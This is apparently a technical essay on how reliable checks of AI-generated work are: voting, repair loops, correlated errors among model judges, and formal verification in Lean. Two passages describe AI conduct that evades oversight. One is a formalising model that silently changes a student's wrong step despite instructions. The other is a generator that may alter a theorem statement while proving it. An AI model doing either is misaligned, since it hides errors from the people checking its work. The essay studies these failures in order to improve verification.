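The formula uses a single p for every step, but a model's chance of being right can vary greatly from step to step. If the right candidate gets 40% of the votes on some step and a single wrong one gets 60%, requiring a lead of three votes selects the right one only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten lowers that to 2%. One such step is enough to make the whole task fail, however reliable the others are.

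Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which equal rows of red and blue pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. As in MAKER, the prompt contained the strategy, and each call made a single move. On most moves the models almost never made a mistake, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time. They usually chose the right move but wrote out the new position incorrectly, dropping or adding a piece in a long row of identical ones.

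The table shows how often they solved the puzzle. "Voting" means first-to-ahead-by-3 voting on single moves.

| Model | Pieces of each colour | Moves | Solved with voting | Solved with LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
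| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

Voting did help where the errors were scattered. Without it, o4-mini solved the 11-piece puzzle only 14% of the time. But GPT-5.2's results with voting go up and down as the puzzle grows, which they would not do if length were the main problem. It solved the 14-piece puzzle every time but never solved the 15-piece one, presumably because the larger puzzle contained a position that it usually got wrong.

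LEAD stands for Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition, and it changes the question instead of repeating it. It handles each move as follows:

1. The model makes several independent attempts at the next move. If they all agree, the program accepts that move.
2. If they disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it.
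3. The program discards any sequence that contradicts a move it has already accepted, and draws a new one.
4. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote for the move in question, and sampling continues until one candidate leads by three.

A hard step can become easy when the model starts from a different position. On the hardest move of the 15-piece puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. Combining sequences from different starting points mattered most. Without it, o4-mini's success on the 13-piece puzzle fell from 76% to 0%, while removing the lookahead reduced it to 28%.

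For o4-mini on the 13-piece puzzle, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting. It also detects a hard move only when the initial attempts disagree, so it accepts a mistake that they all make. At 17 pieces, GPT-5.2's attempts agreed on wrong moves so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to draw 70 votes per move in the first stage. This raised token use to about 44 million, 21 times as much as voting.

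The same problem affects repeated verdicts. A 30% miss rate may mean that the checker has a 30% chance of missing each wrong step on each run, in which case repetition works as in the table of voting rules. Or the checker may miss some wrong steps on nearly every run. The user can distinguish these cases by running the checker ten times on each of a few dozen steps known to be wrong. Any steps that pass almost every time need a different kind of check.

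### When redoing a rejected step helps

Rejecting every doubtful solution loses correct ones, so many systems try to repair the rejected step instead. A repair can also damage a step that was correct. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a condition for when the repairs are worthwhile, using five probabilities:

- *p*: the generator gets the step right the first time
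- *c*: the checker flags the step if it is wrong (one minus the miss rate)
- *r*: the generator fixes a wrong step that the checker has flagged
- *f*: the checker flags the step if it is correct (the false alarm rate)
- *b*: the generator breaks a correct step when it tries to fix it

After one round of checking and repair, the step is correct with probability p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr. The first part covers correct steps that survive, and the second covers wrong steps that the loop repairs. The loop therefore helps only if

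(1 − p)cr > pfb

If r = 0.75 and b = 0.25, a loop with the standard step checker (c = 0.7, f = 0.02) raises a generator's step accuracy from 97% to 98.1%, and the chance that a ten-step solution has no errors rises from 74% to 82%. If the generator already gets 99.9% of steps right, the same loop lowers step accuracy to 99.5%, and the chance of an error-free ten-step solution falls from 99% to 95%. A better generator leaves fewer errors to repair and more correct steps to damage, so a loop that improved an older model's solutions may make a newer, better model's solutions worse.

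Requiring a second run to confirm each objection before any repair makes the loop safer. If the runs are independent, the false alarm rate falls to 0.04% and the catch rate to 49%, and the loop then slightly improves even the 99.9% generator. The strict rule for accepting a solution is the opposite, because a single objection is a good reason not to rely on a step even though it can be a poor reason to rewrite it.

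Dastidar also measured these rates in a commercial system that edits spreadsheets, but for whole tasks instead of single steps. In 397 tasks, the checker flagged 8 results, all of them wrong, and missed another 32 errors. The system repaired 6 of the 8, so c = 0.20 and r = 0.75, with no false alarms. The loop could hardly do harm at those rates, but it raised the system's score by only 1.5 percentage points because the checker missed most errors. Better detection could have added up to 8 points, and better repair only half a point. The company that sells the system ran the evaluation, and the estimate of r is very uncertain because it is based on only 8 flagged results.

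### Why repeated revision levels off

If one round of repair helps, it is tempting to run many. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models what happens when a language model revises its whole answer again and again. In each round, a correct answer stays correct with one fixed probability, and a wrong answer becomes correct with another. The accuracy then approaches

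chance of fixing a wrong answer / (chance of fixing a wrong answer + chance of spoiling a correct one)

If each round fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of correct ones, accuracy approaches 80% whatever its starting point. A model that starts at 50% therefore improves, and one that starts at 90% gets worse. In Dastidar's symbols, the level is cr/(cr + fb). For the loop in the example above, before adding the confirming run, it is 99.1% per step. The loop raises accuracy only if the generator starts below that level, which is why it helped at 97% and did harm at 99.9%.

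Von Neumann used the same kind of calculation for a memory cell that fails with a small probability in every cycle. Each failure is as likely to correct a wrong value as to corrupt a correct one, so the chance that the cell holds the correct value approaches 50%, and the memory becomes useless. Similarly, repeating a step without a better source of information moves the chance of a correct result toward the level at which new errors are as frequent as corrections.

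A user should therefore measure the two rates separately, because the net change in accuracy doesn't show how many correct answers the revisions spoiled. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) does this for model revisions and notes that Liu and Meng (2026) independently arrived at the same two rates.

*Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that real models' accuracy generally stopped improving after one or two rounds of revision. On multiple-choice questions, the models seldom changed a wrong answer. On free-form questions, they corrected many errors early on but then changed correct answers to wrong ones at an increasing rate. The simple model keeps the probabilities of both kinds of change fixed, so its ceiling may be too high for long runs. One or two rounds seems a sensible limit unless the checker provides new information.

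### Building a solution one accepted step at a time

The generator can also discard a rejected step and write a new one before continuing. Balcan and colleagues prove that this can turn a weak generator into a strong one. Their main condition is that whenever the generator's partial solution is correct, its next step has at least a fixed chance α of being correct. With α = 0.2, a ten-step solution written in one go might be correct only once in ten million attempts.

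Now suppose a perfect checker judges each proposed step, and the generator tries again after every rejection. A correct step takes five tries on average, so the whole solution takes about 50. If the system allows up to 31 tries per step and otherwise outputs "I don't know", it completes a solution at least 99% of the time, and every solution it completes is correct. To maintain that 99% rate on longer solutions, the limit on tries per step needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

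Several generators can also share the work, as long as at each step at least one of them has a chance α of continuing correctly. One generator might handle the calculus in a problem and another the geometry, so together they could solve problems that neither could solve alone. For this condition to hold, a correct partial solution must never be a dead end, so the checker has to judge whether each step makes progress as well as whether it is valid.

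Balcan and colleagues assume only that a perfect checker exists among the candidates the system can learn from, not that the user already has one. During training, an expert corrects the checker's mistakes on solutions that the generator and the checker produce together. The theorem separately limits how often the finished system outputs a wrong solution and how often it says "I don't know". The chance of a wrong solution depends on how many wrong steps the checker accepts during training, while false rejections mainly make the system say "I don't know" more often.

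The guarantee is useful only if false acceptances become very rare. Suppose that half of the proposed steps are correct and the system uses the standard checker, which passes 98% of correct steps and 30% of wrong ones. Then 77% of the accepted steps are correct, and a ten-step solution is correct only 7% of the time. That is far better than the generator's 0.1% without a checker, but still too low to rely on. Each retry also gives a wrong step another chance to pass, a problem discussed in a later section.

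Requiring a checker never to accept a wrong step can make training much longer. With 1,000 candidate checkers, a learner that may wrongly accept or wrongly reject steps needs at most about ten corrections. One that must never accept a wrong step may need as many as 999, because it has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate would. In some of the cases Balcan and colleagues analyse, allowing one false acceptance during training removes nearly all of the extra corrections.

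## Getting checkers whose errors are independent

The 99.3% confidence from three runs and an answer check depends on the runs missing different errors. If they tend to miss the same errors, the later runs mostly repeat the first. *Shared errors* are mistakes that several checkers, or several runs of one checker, make on the same cases more often than by chance.

### A blind spot in the standard case

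Suppose 20% of wrong solutions contain a flaw that the step checker misses on every run, while its overall miss rate stays at 30%. It then misses 12.5% of the flaws in the other wrong solutions, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. A user who ran the checker once on each labelled case would see no difference from the original checker.

If the three runs were independent, 2.7% of the flaws would get past all three. With the blind spot, 20.2% do (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³), so the likelihood ratio of three clean passes falls from 35 to 4.7.

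| How the checks err | Chance correct after three clean runs and a pass from the answer check |
|---|---|
| All errors are independent | 99.3% |
| The step runs share the blind spot | 95% |
| The answer check also passes exactly those solutions | 79% |

In the last row, the answer check still accepts 20% of wrong solutions, but these are the same ones whose flawed step always gets past the step checker. The answer check alone would give 80%, so running the step checker three times on each of ten steps adds nothing. The figure is slightly below 80% because any of the ten steps in a correct solution can trigger a false alarm, while the flawed step in a wrong solution always passes.

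A fourth run wouldn't help either. The first three catch nearly every flaw outside the blind spot, and each further run rejects some more correct solutions. Han (2026) proves in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* that if a share *b* of wrong answers passes every run, the likelihood ratio of any number of passes can't exceed 1/*b*. Here *b* is 0.2, so the limit is 5. Raising the probability that an answer is correct from 50% to 99% with this kind of check would require *b* to be about 0.01 or less.

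Shared errors also slow progress when no wrong answer passes every time. Han gives an example where a checker accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, but accepts some much more often than others. Half of the answers are correct, the checker never rejects a correct one, and its verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

| Passes in a row | Chance correct if runs are independent | Chance correct with the correlation |
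|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The first time an answer passes a check, the checker's error rates determine how much more confident we should be in it. Later passes by the same checker provide less evidence than those rates imply, because each run removes the wrong answers that are easy to catch, and those that remain are increasingly ones that fool the checker. After five passes, someone who assumed the runs' errors were independent would underestimate the chance that the answer is wrong by a factor of 20.

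Correct answers can also differ in how often they pass, and then repeating the check can do harm. In another of Han's examples, a checker passes 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. A single pass is good evidence that an answer is correct, but few correct answers pass nearly every time, so the answers that pass every run in a long enough series are mostly wrong.

### Two formulas

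The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent checkers that would carry as much information as a given panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of checkers. To find φ, the user records each checker's verdict on each labelled case as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, computes the correlation for every pair of checkers, and takes the average. If φ is 0, *k* checkers count as *k* votes, and if φ is 1, they count as one. If φ is above 0, a panel of any size counts as at most 1/φ votes. In the blind-spot example, φ among wrong solutions is 0.58, so three runs count as about 1.4 votes. The formula describes how much steadier a vote becomes as the panel grows, not the probability that a unanimous verdict is right.

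The other formula gives the error that remains in a majority vote of infinitely many checkers:

error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a model in which each checker has a hidden score for each case and errs when the score exceeds a cut-off. One part of the score is common to all the checkers, such as how misleading the case is, and the rest is particular to each checker. Both parts follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The symbols are:

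- *p*: the chance that a single checker is right
- ρ: the correlation between two checkers' hidden scores
- Φ(x): the chance that a standard normal variable is below x
- Φ⁻¹(p): the value that such a variable stays below with probability *p*, which is the cut-off

As the panel grows, the checkers' individual parts cancel out, so the majority errs whenever the common part alone exceeds the cut-off. For p = 0.8, the cut-off is 0.84. If ρ = 0.6, the majority errs with probability Φ(−0.84/√0.6) ≈ Φ(−1.09) ≈ 0.14. Even an unlimited number of such checkers would reduce the error only from 20% to 14%, whereas independent checkers would reduce it towards zero.

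φ measures the correlation between checkers' visible errors, while ρ measures the correlation between their hidden scores, so one can't be substituted for the other. For checkers that are right 80% of the time, ρ = 0.6 corresponds to φ of about 0.37. Using 0.6 in the first formula would give a cap of 1.7 effective votes instead of the correct 2.7.

### How much checkers share in practice

Software engineers have tried to get independent errors through *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a vote among their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this idea by running 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases. Individually, the versions were very reliable, but they failed together far more often than they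 would have if their failures had been independent. Programmers who work separately can still find the same parts of a problem difficult.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how well nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli took their majority label as the truth. The average φ was 0.391, so the nine judges amounted to only 2.18 effective votes.

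The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. With independent errors, a unanimous verdict would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" are arguable. Those items don't fully explain the result, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of the people agreed. On a different task, choosing the better of two responses, it had 1.99.

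Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which judged factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model judged every item four times. When they reran a model with some randomness, its errors were nearly identical across runs, with a median ρ of 1.00. Taking the majority vote of three runs therefore gained almost nothing. Pairs of open models from different families had an average ρ of about 0.6, close to Kohli's result when both are put on the same scale.

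Those models had to answer with one word. In a smaller fact-checking test with five models, letting them reason before answering reduced the correlation between reruns from 1.00 to 0.80. The estimate is uncertain (plausibly 0.60 to 0.98), but it suggests that a user who plans to repeat a check should let the model reason each time. A correlation of 0.80 is still far from the independence assumed in the earlier table of voting rules.

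Reasoning has a less consistent effect on the errors that *different* models share. Kohli found that reasoning raised φ from 0.391 to 0.456. In Li and Hai's eleven open models, the estimated correlation on wrong cases fell in all four tasks, though the fall in maths could be due to chance. Among eight stronger commercial models, they found no clear change in the two tasks where they could measure the correlation.

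Adding many more models brings modest benefits. When Li and Hai enlarged random committees from 3 to 25 models, a measure of loss combining false rejections and false acceptances fell by 11% to 21% in three tasks. In maths, where many of the smaller models were close to guessing, the loss rose slightly.

Complete agreement among checkers can be weaker evidence than near agreement. Li and Hai show this in a simulation of nine checkers that each pass 75% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones. If the checkers' verdicts are more strongly correlated on wrong answers than on correct ones, nine approvals can have a lower likelihood ratio than eight, because a unanimous pass may be a sign that all nine made the same mistake.

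### Using a model from another family

Lu and colleagues compared how well models check their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from other families. They measured the gain from checking as how much more often accepted answers are correct than the generator's answers overall. The gain was smallest for self-checks, slightly larger for same-family checks, and largest for cross-family checks. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

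The similarity of the models' solutions seems to matter as well as their family. Lu and colleagues measured how close different models' solutions were in meaning and found that a checker accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions were more like the generator's, even if the two models came from different families. In both families they examined, training models to reason made them accept more of their own wrong answers but improved their checking of answers from other families.

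Part of the cross-family advantage may arise because the other families include weaker generators, whose mistakes are easier to catch, and because a strong model that checks itself has fewer errors to remove. The results therefore support using a checker from another family, but they probably overstate how much it would help with a particular strong generator's answers.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate accuracy from independence. If two checkers have miss rates m₁ and m₂, the share of wrong answers that both pass is:

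m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The next table applies the formula to some possible pairs.

| Miss rates | φ on wrong answers | Wrong answers that both pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 0 | 9.0% |
| 30% and 30% | 0.36 | 16.6% |
| 30% and 30% | 0.26 | 14.5% |
| 25% and 25% | 0.36 | 13.0% |
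| 30% and 40% | 0.26 | 17.8% |

Lowering φ from 0.36 to 0.26 helps less than reducing both checkers' miss rates from 30% to 25%. Replacing one checker with a more independent but weaker one can even let more wrong answers through.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those two values of φ. They had 15 open models assess fixed claims, and used a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activations. The correlation averaged 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. However, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, and with another kind of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so knowing whether two models share a family is little help in predicting how well they will work as a pair.

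Kohli's results also suggest that choosing judges from different model families is not a reliable way to get independent errors. The average φ was 0.44 for pairs within a family and 0.39 for pairs across families. The three most correlated pairs were all cross-family, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the number of effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93, partly because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

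A different model helped more clearly in a test of document and code review. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents, scripts and pieces of code written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by a different model together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the improvement may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The cheapest outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Opus. The records of the same-model reviews also lack the raw outputs, so those results are less secure.

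*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) shows that a checker can become much less useful on harder problems. Its checker accepted at most 5.2% of wrong answers on each of three problem sets, but the share of correct answers it passed fell from 86.7% on school maths to 60.8% and 25.0% on the harder sets. If it accepted 5.2% of wrong answers on all three, the likelihood ratio of a pass would fall from about 17 to about 5. A user should therefore choose a second checker mainly for its strength on the problems at hand, and only secondarily for its model family.

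Choosing models that write differently may work better than choosing models from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) collected 38 models' responses to open-ended prompts and used file compression to measure how much structure each pair of models shared, after adjusting for length and the mix of characters. Pairs that shared less structure gave the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated sets of questions, even after controlling for the models' ability and how similar their responses were in meaning.

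The correlation was modest, averaging −0.22. Five-model panels chosen for this kind of difference gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than panels of similar ability. The method needs no labelled answers, so it could help a user shortlist checkers, but the reduction is too small to treat the panel's errors as independent.

Adjusting the votes for family membership has had mixed results. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, studied 17 models from eight families that answer questions about images. Error correlations averaged 0.67 between models in the same family and 0.53 between models in different families, and the whole group was worth 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. Bugaud combined the votes within each family, then combined the families' results, giving more weight to the stronger families. Accuracy rose by 0.49 points on one test and by 0.25 on another, where the gain could be due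 to chance, but fell by 0.60 on a third. The third test required reading text in images, which the largest family was particularly good at. A gentler adjustment that took account of each family's best model raised accuracy on all three tests, by 0.17 to 0.31 points.

### Changing what the checker does or sees

Checking an answer in a new session keeps the model from seeing the conversation that produced it. Han cites work by Tsui (2025) in which 14 open models failed to correct an average of 64.5% of their own errors, although they caught the same errors when someone else appeared to have made them. Song found a much smaller effect. The combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could be due to chance. A new session takes little extra work, so it is a reasonable default, but the model still has the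 same gaps in its knowledge.

**Solving the problem again without seeing the answer** prevents the proposed answer from influencing the checker. However, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that on medical image questions, 79.0% of a model's fresh answers were compatible with its original error. The model was looking at the same image with the same weaknesses, so agreement between two such attempts would give false reassurance. Disagreement would still be useful. *Verification Mirage* uses it to identify the smallest visible feature that would distinguish the two answers, then has a fresh observer report on that feature without seeing either answer.

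**Working backwards from the answer.** Lu and colleagues cite several methods in which a model assumes the proposed answer is correct and tries to recover a missing part of the question. In the cookie problem, a user could hide the "2" and ask what number of dozens would give 16 people 12 cookies each. That makes 192 cookies, or 16 dozen, so the missing number would be 4. The original question has a 2 there, so the proposed answer must be wrong. But a checker that repeated the misreading and counted the hidden number twice would still recover 2 and accept the answer. Working backwards changes the calculation, but there is little direct evidence of how independent it makes the checker's errors.

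**Different instructions.** A badly worded prompt can cause shared errors among the checkers that use it. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) simulated this for a majority vote of five runs, each with an error rate of 35%. The vote raised accuracy by 11.0 points when errors were independent, but by only 5.1 points when they had a common cause in the prompt. When errors were deliberately aligned, the vote lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. These figures depend on how strong the simulation made each common cause. Kohli tried different prompts on real models and found almost no change in effective votes, but all nine judges received the same new wording each time, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if each judge had different instructions.

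**Different information.** *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, gives its step checker only the claim and the earlier results it depends on. The checker has to restate the claim, derive it by another route where it can, and test special cases. This makes it harder for the checker to copy the original argument, but *Solver Agent* doesn't measure whether the errors become independent.

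Hiding information can also remove something the checker needs, such as the original question when the error comes from misreading it. In Song's experiment, withholding the original requirements slightly improved the scores of the two weaker outside reviewers but not GPT-5.4's.

Reading a model's internal activations instead of its stated answers can reduce shared errors without making errors more independent. Gorbett and colleagues compared the two methods with both set to accept the same number of claims. The share of false claims that two models both accepted fell from 13.3% with stated answers to 9.1% with activations, but nearly all of the improvement came from better accuracy. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.25 for stated answers and 0.28 for activations.

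A source, a calculation or an experiment can supply evidence that the generator did not have. Running code or using a proof assistant does this most fully, because it replaces a model's opinion of the work with a mechanical result.

People are a plausible source of independent judgement, but the evidence is limited. Kohli estimated that ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. The comparison favours people because the right answers were the majority labels of the same crowd. It also measures how often people err together, but the user needs to know how often a person misses the same errors as the models. A reviewer should at least reach a verdict before seeing the models' verdicts, so that the models' agreement can't influence it.

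### Measuring shared errors before relying on agreement

The earlier test of two checks on labelled cases extends to larger panels and repeated runs:

1. **Collect the generator's own errors.** A reasonable start is 200 wrong answers and a similar number of correct ones, from the kind of problem that the checkers will face. Han warns that a checker can do very well on planted errors and still miss the ones its generator tends to make.
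2. **Run every checker separately.** Each should use its final prompt and run at least twice on every wrong answer. Two runs are enough to estimate the correlation, but finding a blind spot takes more, such as the ten runs suggested earlier.
3. **Count the joint errors.** For wrong answers, φ is the share that both checkers pass minus m₁m₂, divided by √(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)). In the standard case, two independent runs would both miss about 18 of 200 flawed steps. With the 20% blind spot, they would both miss about 43. The same calculation for correct answers shows whether false rejections also coincide.
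4. **Compare whole combinations.** The best panel is the one that passes few wrong answers while keeping enough correct ones, even if another panel has a lower φ. If the user tries many combinations, the winner will look better than it is, so it needs a test on new cases.
5. **Calculate the value of agreement directly.** As with a double pass, the user can count the likelihood ratio from the labelled cases.
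6. **Read the wrong answers that every checker passed.** If they have something in common, such as a misread condition or an outdated fact, the next check should target it.

Kohli's estimate of effective votes settled after about 200 items, but justifying high confidence when all the checks agree takes more. If none of 200 wrong answers passes every check, the true pass rate for wrong answers could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. In the standard case, 44% of correct answers pass the answer check and three step runs, so the likelihood ratio could be as low as 29. That would support a confidence of about 97%, not 99.3%.

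Without labels, a user can still find some shared errors by testing contradictory claims. Gorbett and colleagues asked each model about pairs such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", where exactly one claim is true. If two models accept both claims, they have made a shared error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this test found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. It can't find cases where both models accept only the false claim, because these look the same as agreement on the truth.

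## Replacing judgement with execution and formal proof

Models that check the same argument can all make the same mistake. A program that redoes a calculation, runs code or verifies a formal proof follows fixed rules, so persuasive wording doesn't affect its result. On steps that such a program can check, the miss rate can fall close to zero.

Checking only some of the steps this way still helps. Suppose in the standard case a program checks five of the ten steps without error and the model checks the other five. If the wrong step is equally likely to be any of the ten, the average miss rate falls from 30% to 15%, and the likelihood ratio of a clean pass doubles to 6.5. If the solution also passes the answer check, its chance of being correct is 96% instead of 93%. If the program checks nine steps, that chance rises to 99.2%, about the same as with three independent runs of the model.

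These figures assume that the program checks the same step that appears in the solution. Usually a model first has to translate the step into code or a formal statement, and it can get this wrong. The remaining doubt is then mostly about whether the translation matches the original step.

### Running a calculation

If a program recomputes 8 × 24 = 192 and 192 / 16 = 12, both lines of the wrong cookie solution pass because the arithmetic is right. The error was a misreading that happened before any arithmetic. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) also points out that recomputing a result certifies the computation but not the answer.

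In Yin's own experiment, a language model broke maths problems into parts, and the system checked the parts with SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra. The checker passed all 42 of its own tests, yet the whole system solved only 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the model alone solved all 20 every time. Much of the trouble came from the model giving the checker the wrong sub-problems. The model's perfect score left no room for improvement, so the result doesn't show that such checks are useless on harder problems.

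Yin also separates *correctness*, which means that every proposed answer satisfies the condition, from *completeness*, which means that no answer is missing. In one problem, the system proposed a = 2 when the full answer was a = 0 or a = 2. Substituting 2 confirmed that it satisfied the condition, but substitution could not reveal the missing 0 because the system had not proposed it.

The remedy was to have SymPy solve the equation and compare all the solutions with the claimed answer, instead of testing the proposed value. This exposed the error. The method works only for problems that the solver can handle completely, such as low-degree polynomial equations, and the user should define those problems in advance. No program can list every possible explanation for a patient's symptoms, so a mechanical check of a diagnosis can test particular claims but can't establish that nothing was missed.

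### Testing a program

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A pass shows that the program was right on that input. If a bug affects 1% of inputs, 100 random tests will all miss it 37% of the time, and 500 will all miss it less than 1% of the time. Both sets of tests will almost certainly miss a bug that affects one input in a million. When Yin used sampled values to check answers to maths problems, all three false passes occurred because the sample left out the values that mattered.

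The expected outputs can also be wrong. If a model misreads a request and then writes both the program and the tests, the program can pass every test and still do the wrong thing. Someone should write or review the tests from the original request, without looking at the program. The number of tests also matters, and most problems in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming tasks, have only three to five test assertions, according to Yin.

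### Checking a proof in Lean

Lean is a programming language in which people and models write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the *kernel* checks every inference. A proof that passes shows that the stated theorem follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions it uses, but that theorem may not be the one the user wanted.

For example, the extreme value theorem implies that a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 reaches a maximum somewhere in that interval. The following Lean theorem looks similar:

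```
theorem has_maximum (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hf : ContinuousOn f (Set.Icc 0 1)) :
    ∀ y ∈ Set.Icc (0:ℝ) 1, ∃ x ∈ Set.Icc (0:ℝ) 1, f y ≤ f x :=
  fun y hy => ⟨y, hy, le_refl (f y)⟩
```

In words, for every point y in the interval there is a point x where f is at least as large as it is at y, which is trivially true because x can be y itself. The real theorem reverses the order, so that a single x works for every y. The proof is valid but proves almost nothing, and it never uses the condition that f is continuous, which is a useful warning sign.

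The answer-level check is therefore still needed, but only to judge whether the formal statement matches the question, and it can ignore the proof. This can save a lot of reading. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. The final statement takes only a line or two, and Lean's main library already contained a version to compare it with.

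The intermediate theorems do not have to match anything in an informal proof, because the kernel checks that they lead to the final theorem. But when a user formalises each step of an informal argument separately, every translation must be faithful. In *Safe*, a 2025 system of this kind that Yin reviews, Lean checks the proof of each step, but a model writes the statement to be proved.

The generator can also change the statement while writing the proof. *Updates* (2026) recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate directory and using the tools SafeVerify and Comparator to confirm that the finished proofs match them.

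### How often the formal statement is wrong

*Autoformalisation* is a model's translation of ordinary mathematical language into a formal language. The translation is *faithful* if it keeps the meaning of the original. The measured rate of unfaithful translations varies with the model and the material, and they are more common where they do the most harm.

*LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, the system silently corrected a student's small mistake, such as a missing transpose that made the matrix dimensions incompatible. It did this despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong.

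If the translator silently corrects a wrong step, the check can miss the error even if the Lean kernel never makes a mistake. If Lean could prove all 22 unfaithful translations, it would pass 19% of the wrong steps, and the likelihood ratio of a clean pass would be only about 5, not much better than the model checker's 3.3 in the standard case. If only the 12 corrected steps passed, the ratio would be about 10. These were students' mistakes, and a translator may treat a model's mistakes differently.

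*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) looked for unfaithful Lean statements of whole problems by checking whether two different answers could both be proved. If a problem has only one answer, a statement that can be proved with either 6 or 12 filled in can't be faithful to it. The test flagged 1.8% of problems when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the statements. With a range of other translators, it flagged 5.4% of all statements, or about 12% of those with a proof for at least one answer.

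The test gives a lower bound on the number of unfaithful statements, because an unfaithful statement can still have a single provable answer. It was more reliable than the judges who reviewed its results. Two judges agreed that 187 of the 225 flagged statements were unfaithful and that 17 were faithful, but they changed their verdict on all 17 after learning that two answers had passed for each.

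Only 46% of the other translators' statements passed with any answer. A statement can fail because it is false, because the translation is bad, or because the prover didn't find a proof that exists. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that the original step is wrong, and sending the step to another checker is normally better than rejecting it.

Translating a request into a program specification raises the same problem. ScienceToStartup summarises an evaluation in which Claude's specifications were "arguably valid" for 98.8% of problems, but only 81.3% also passed the benchmark's stricter equivalence test. The gap suggests that people can disagree about what counts as a match.

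### Detecting unfaithful statements

Having a model compare the formal statement with the question is the simplest method, but it misses many errors. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) tested ways to detect these errors on 2,183 pairs of informal and formal statements. A model judge caught 63.3% of the unfaithful formal statements, while checking only that the statement is well formed in Lean caught 41.2%.

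Their own method caught 89.6% and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. It tests what a statement implies:

1. The program makes altered copies of the original statement, for instance by swapping "for every" and "there is" or by dropping a condition.
2. A model proposes further claims, called probes, that should follow from the original but not from an altered copy, or the reverse.
3. Lean's automatic tools try to establish which probes follow from the formal statement and which imply it.
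4. If the results differ too much from what the original predicts, the method flags the statement.

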